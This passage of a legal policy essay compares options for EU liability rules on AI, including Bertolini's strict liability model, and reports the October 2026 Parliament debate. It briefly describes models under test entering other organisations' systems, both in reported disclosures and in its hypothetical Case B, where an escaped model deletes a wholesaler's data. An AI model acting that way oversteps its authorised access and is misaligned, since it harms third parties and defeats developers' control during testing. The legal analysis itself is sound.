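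Still, the maximum fine depends on turnover, not the danger, so it may be too low to deter a small company with a very capable model. The Commission must also discover the breach, and it may impose much less than the maximum. It would learn of some breaches only from the people harmed.

Direct safety duties avoid the problem of limited assets. If the Commission orders a provider to correct a flaw or keeps a dangerous model off the market, it can prevent harm even if the provider could not have paid for it. Enforcement may also cost less than litigation. Polinsky and Shavell found that for every dollar victims receive through the American product liability system, the two sides spend more than a dollar in total on legal expenses.

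Some authors would nevertheless give liability the leading role. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the draft AI Act for trying to work backwards from a vast range of possible harms to their causes. They wanted the main form of regulation to be liability, divided between developers and the companies that use their models. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejected the view that liability should only fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, made a political version of the argument in September 2026. When Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, he replied that product liability and market pressure already discipline them and that they should stop asking for an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar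 tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Constantin's claim that Europe had reached the same conclusion about liability is only partly true, because the EU also kept the AI Act's safety duties and withdrew the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022.

The argument for relying mainly on liability is strongest for harms the developer can afford to compensate. The developer usually knows more about its model than any regulator, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge even where no rule requires specific precautions. For the largest risks, Weil's case depends on punitive damages, which European claimants are very unlikely to get, so the EU has to rely mainly on the Commission finding out about a danger in time and having the staff and expertise to act on it.

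## Whether the EU needs new liability rules

Fines and safety duties may do more than lawsuits to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't compensate the user in Case A or the wholesaler in Case B. EU lawmakers have five main options. They could keep the present law, revive the 2022 proposal, adopt the software liability regulation that Hacker recommended in 2024, adopt the strict liability model that Bertolini recommended in 2025, or write a new act that also covers the development and testing of models. Each is judged here by whether it would make the model provider pay in the two cases.

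### Present law and the two earlier proposals

Under present law, the user in Case A will have a reasonable claim against the provider once the revised Product Liability Directive applies, if the court accepts that the model itself was defective. The wholesaler in Case B must prove under national law that the provider ran its test carelessly. In Germany, the wholesaler's claim may also depend on who owned the disks that held its records.

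Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would help neither of them much. Neither AI system is high-risk, so neither claimant could get a disclosure order under it. The user would probably sue under the revised directive anyway, because its disclosure rule and presumptions are broader. The wholesaler would gain a presumption of causation, but causation is the easiest part of its case to prove.

Hacker's regulation would do more, because it would cover general-purpose AI whatever its purpose. The wholesaler would benefit most, because it could ask a court for the provider's logs. But if the regulation used the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, the provider could argue that its unreleased prototype was not covered. Even with the logs, the wholesaler would have to prove fault.

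### Bertolini's strict liability model

Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, wrote for the same parliamentary committee as Hacker but thought that better rules of evidence were the wrong solution. Under Bertolini's model, a claimant would have to prove that a high-risk system caused the damage, but not that there was fault or a defect. The company responsible could defend itself only by showing force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control, and not by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Bertolini would also consider an exception for victims who behaved recklessly.

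The model builds on Parliament's 2020 resolution, which Axel Voss, a German conservative, drafted. The resolution made the "operator" of a high-risk system, meaning whoever controls and benefits from it, strictly liable. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some immaterial harm. Bertolini would remove the caps, because €2 million is far more than the damage a smart-home device is likely to cause and far too little for a driverless car accident with several victims.

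The 2020 text also allowed a system to have several operators, all jointly liable. Bertolini objects that joint liability does not help when nobody knows what went wrong. If a driver with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm crashes, the driver may have steered badly, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or the maintenance company may have missed a fault. Joint liability lets the victim collect from any liable company, but the victim first has to show which companies are liable.

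Bertolini would therefore make a single operator pay, normally the last company that used the system to provide the victim with a product or service. That company could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. It may have paid for many similar accidents, so it can combine the claims and afford an investigation that no single victim could. It can also negotiate a lower price or change supplier. EU consumer sales law similarly requires a shop to put right a faulty product even if the manufacturer caused the fault.

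An alternative is to make both the provider and the deployer of a system strictly liable, each for its own activity. Someone harmed by a product would sue the company whose name is on it, and someone harmed when a business used the system would sue that business. Bertolini prefers this alternative because it fits the AI Act.

Bertolini would apply the model only to high-risk systems. A second set of rules for all other AI would have no clear limits, because the Act's definition of AI could include even a smart toothbrush. Companies partly decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, so Bertolini also wants an official procedure to settle this before an accident.

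### Why Bertolini preferred withdrawal to the 2022 proposal

Bertolini considered strict liability for high-risk systems the best option. The second-best was a fault-based rule that would require operators of these systems to prove that they had been careful. Simply withdrawing the 2022 proposal ranked third, and adopting it unchanged ranked last.

One reason was that the proposal would have required courts to combine new EU presumptions with many national concepts of fault and causation, for little benefit to claimants. Bertolini expected courts to avoid this difficulty by relying on national strict liability rules. The other reason was that once the EU had a directive on AI liability, however weak, lawmakers would consider the problem solved and would not write a better one.

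The history of product liability supports the second reason, since the EU took almost 40 years to replace the 1985 directive. But the 2022 proposal required the Commission to consider after five years whether strict liability was necessary, so lawmakers would at least have had to return to the question. Withdrawal has not led to a better law so far, and people injured by AI have neither the limited help the proposal offered nor the stronger protection of strict liability. Bertolini's ranking makes sense only if withdrawal makes a strict liability law more likely.

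### Why this model might not reach model providers

Neither case involves a high-risk system, so Bertolini's model would not apply. Lawmakers could add wellbeing chatbots to the high-risk list, but the user in Case A would then have a strict liability claim against the wellbeing company, which cannot pay it and does not have the insurance that Bertolini expects such companies to buy.

The model provider might escape direct liability even when the system is high-risk. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model. An employer uses the tool, which wrongly rejects an applicant because of a flaw in the model, and the applicant loses €30,000 in earnings. The applicant would sue the employer, who would seek recourse from the software firm, which would in turn seek it from the model provider. If the contract capped the provider's liability at the fees the firm had paid it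 that year, and those came to €5,000, the provider would pay no more than that.

The AI Act's definition of a provider, which Bertolini quotes, also includes developers of general-purpose models, so an applicant could argue that the model provider is directly liable. But the proposed rule is about harm from a high-risk system, and the software firm is the provider of that system.

Bertolini wants the law to give operators an express right of recourse, and suggests that they could also sue manufacturers under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive would not help in this example because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The express right would be worth little if a contract could limit it, so Bertolini's model would work better with Hacker's proposed ban on such terms.

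### The October 2026 debate

After AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' systems, some members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, used a plenary debate on 22 October to criticise the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal and urge the Commission to bring it back. According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI.

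Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison fits Case A, but the revised Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product, like a charger. Case B is more like a charger that catches fire in the manufacturer's laboratory and burns down the business next door, which product liability law does not cover. Van Sparrentak's demand for rules on testing therefore addresses a gap in the law, but Agius Saliba's demand for the old directive mostly does not.

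Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook. She accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones.

For the Commission, Jozef Síkela said that it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". Síkela added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. A week earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

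Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari but wants more rules. In the debate, Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release, incident notification and liability. The wholesaler in Case B could learn from a notification whose model had entered its systems. But the Agency inspects nuclear sites and does not compensate anyone, so liability would need its own rules. Those rules would probably take years if they depended on agreement with the United States and China.

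Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Politico report. It would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so it might reach the provider in Case B but not the one in Case A. OpenAI's position is unclear, because by April 2026 the company was supporting a US state bill to limit liability for catastrophic harm, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a duty could help a court decide who was careless, but it would also let the provider in Case B argue that the wholesaler should have protected itself better.

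The Commission does not appear to have announced a new liability proposal since the debate.

### What an act on development and testing would need

An act on development and testing could cover only harm that happens during development, such as the escape in Case B. Or it could cover harm that results from how a company developed its model, whenever the harm occurs, which would include Case A.

To help the wholesaler, the act would have to apply before a model reaches the market, whatever the model's purpose. It would also have to let companies claim compensation for deleted data and lost profits. A fault-based act would add little to national law unless the provider had to prove it had been careful.

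Strict liability would be simpler, because the wholesaler would have to prove only its loss and that the provider's model had caused it. Some American authors already advocate it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI poses risks to digital infrastructure that no developer can fully remove. US courts apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, for much the same reason.

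A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is narrower. It would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, so the wholesaler's €3 million loss would be very unlikely to qualify. However, an EU act could usefully copy the bill's rule that a developer can never defend itself by arguing that its model acted on its own.

Strict liability for tests could also make companies test less. The test in Case B was meant to find security weaknesses. A provider that pays for every accident during testing, but not for harm from dangers it failed to discover, has a reason to skip risky tests. An act that also covered harm after release would reduce this problem, because skipping a test could then cost the provider more later.

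The table compares the options.

| Option | Would the provider pay in Case A? | Would the provider pay in Case B? |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Possibly, if the model itself was defective | Possibly, if the wholesaler proves carelessness and national law covers its losses |
| The 2022 proposal, unchanged | Little more likely than now | Little more likely than now |
| Hacker's 2024 regulation | Somewhat more likely, mainly in a negligence claim | More likely, if the regulation covers unreleased models |
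| Bertolini's 2025 model | No more likely than now, because the chatbot is not high-risk | No more likely than now, because the model is not high-risk |
| A strict liability act on harm during development and testing | No more likely than now | Yes, if the act covers business losses |
| A strict liability act on harm during or resulting from development | Yes, if the user proves that the model caused the injury | Yes, if the act covers business losses |

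### Fragmentation across 27 national laws

Supporters of EU legislation argue that national differences become harder to remove over time. Germany passed a law on automated driving in 2021, and Italy was considering its own AI bill when Bertolini wrote. Once courts, insurers and companies have adapted to a national rule, governments are reluctant to give it up. Companies then face 27 sets of rules, so they can end up with more regulation if the EU doesn't legislate. Liability rules can also affect how companies design products. If the manufacturer of a driverless car always pays for accidents, it may leave out the steering wheel, whereas a rule that makes the owner pay could lead to a different design.

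Opponents can reply that national tort law already compensates people for new kinds of harm, as Bertolini accepts. Differences between national liability rules are also less of an obstacle to trade than differences in technical standards, because a provider can sell the same model everywhere and set money aside for claims. National courts can try several solutions before the EU chooses one. Governments also strongly resist EU changes to their civil law. The Commission's 2011 proposal for a common European sales law failed, even though its scope was limited.

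The fragmentation argument supports an EU rule on who pays and for which losses, but only weakly supports reviving the 2022 proposal, which would have left both questions to national law. For model providers, differences between national laws matter most in cases like Case B, where a French court might compensate lost profits that a German court would not.

### The cost to smaller developers

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warned that strict liability could restrict open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The second effect is plausible, because a provider that has to pay for harm done through other companies' products may prefer to sell the products itself.

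Small model developers would be more exposed than large ones. Suppose a small developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of having to pay €5 million. That averages only €10,000 a year, but having to pay the €5 million would bankrupt it. Insurance could solve the problem, but insurers may charge far more than €10,000 a year for a risk they do not yet understand, or refuse to cover it.

However, a developer with few users will usually face few claims, whereas preparing documents for a regulator can cost a small company as much as a large one. Many small companies are also integrators, and they benefit if victims can sue the model provider directly. Bertolini's single-operator approach could instead hurt them, because a small integrator would have to pay the victim first and then pursue a much larger supplier for the money.

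Lawmakers could protect most small developers by limiting strict liability to systemic-risk models. Large models that anyone can download would then be the hardest case, because their developers cannot recall the copies or charge every user for the cost of insurance. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold these developers responsible anyway, on the grounds that they chose to release the model. This rule is defensible for dangers the developer could have found before release, but much harsher when someone else has deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

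### Whether fines can replace compensation

Public enforcement has advantages over lawsuits. The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, does not need an injured person who can afford a lawyer, and can deal with harm to the public that no individual could claim for.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, according to Soares. If the Commission fined the provider in Case B €1.5 billion, the wholesaler would still be without its €3 million. Enforcement may also be weaker than the law allows. Voss has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, including over companies' failure to take sufficient measures against losing control of their models, according to Jahangir.

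The Commission relies on product liability law to compensate victims, which is a fair answer for the user in Case A. But neither law Síkela mentioned gives the wholesaler a right to compensation.

A smaller reform, modelled on competition law, could connect the two systems by requiring national courts to accept a Commission finding that a provider broke the AI Act and by giving victims some access to the evidence. That would spare the wholesaler much of the work of proving a breach, but only if the Commission had investigated the incident and the Act applied to unreleased models.
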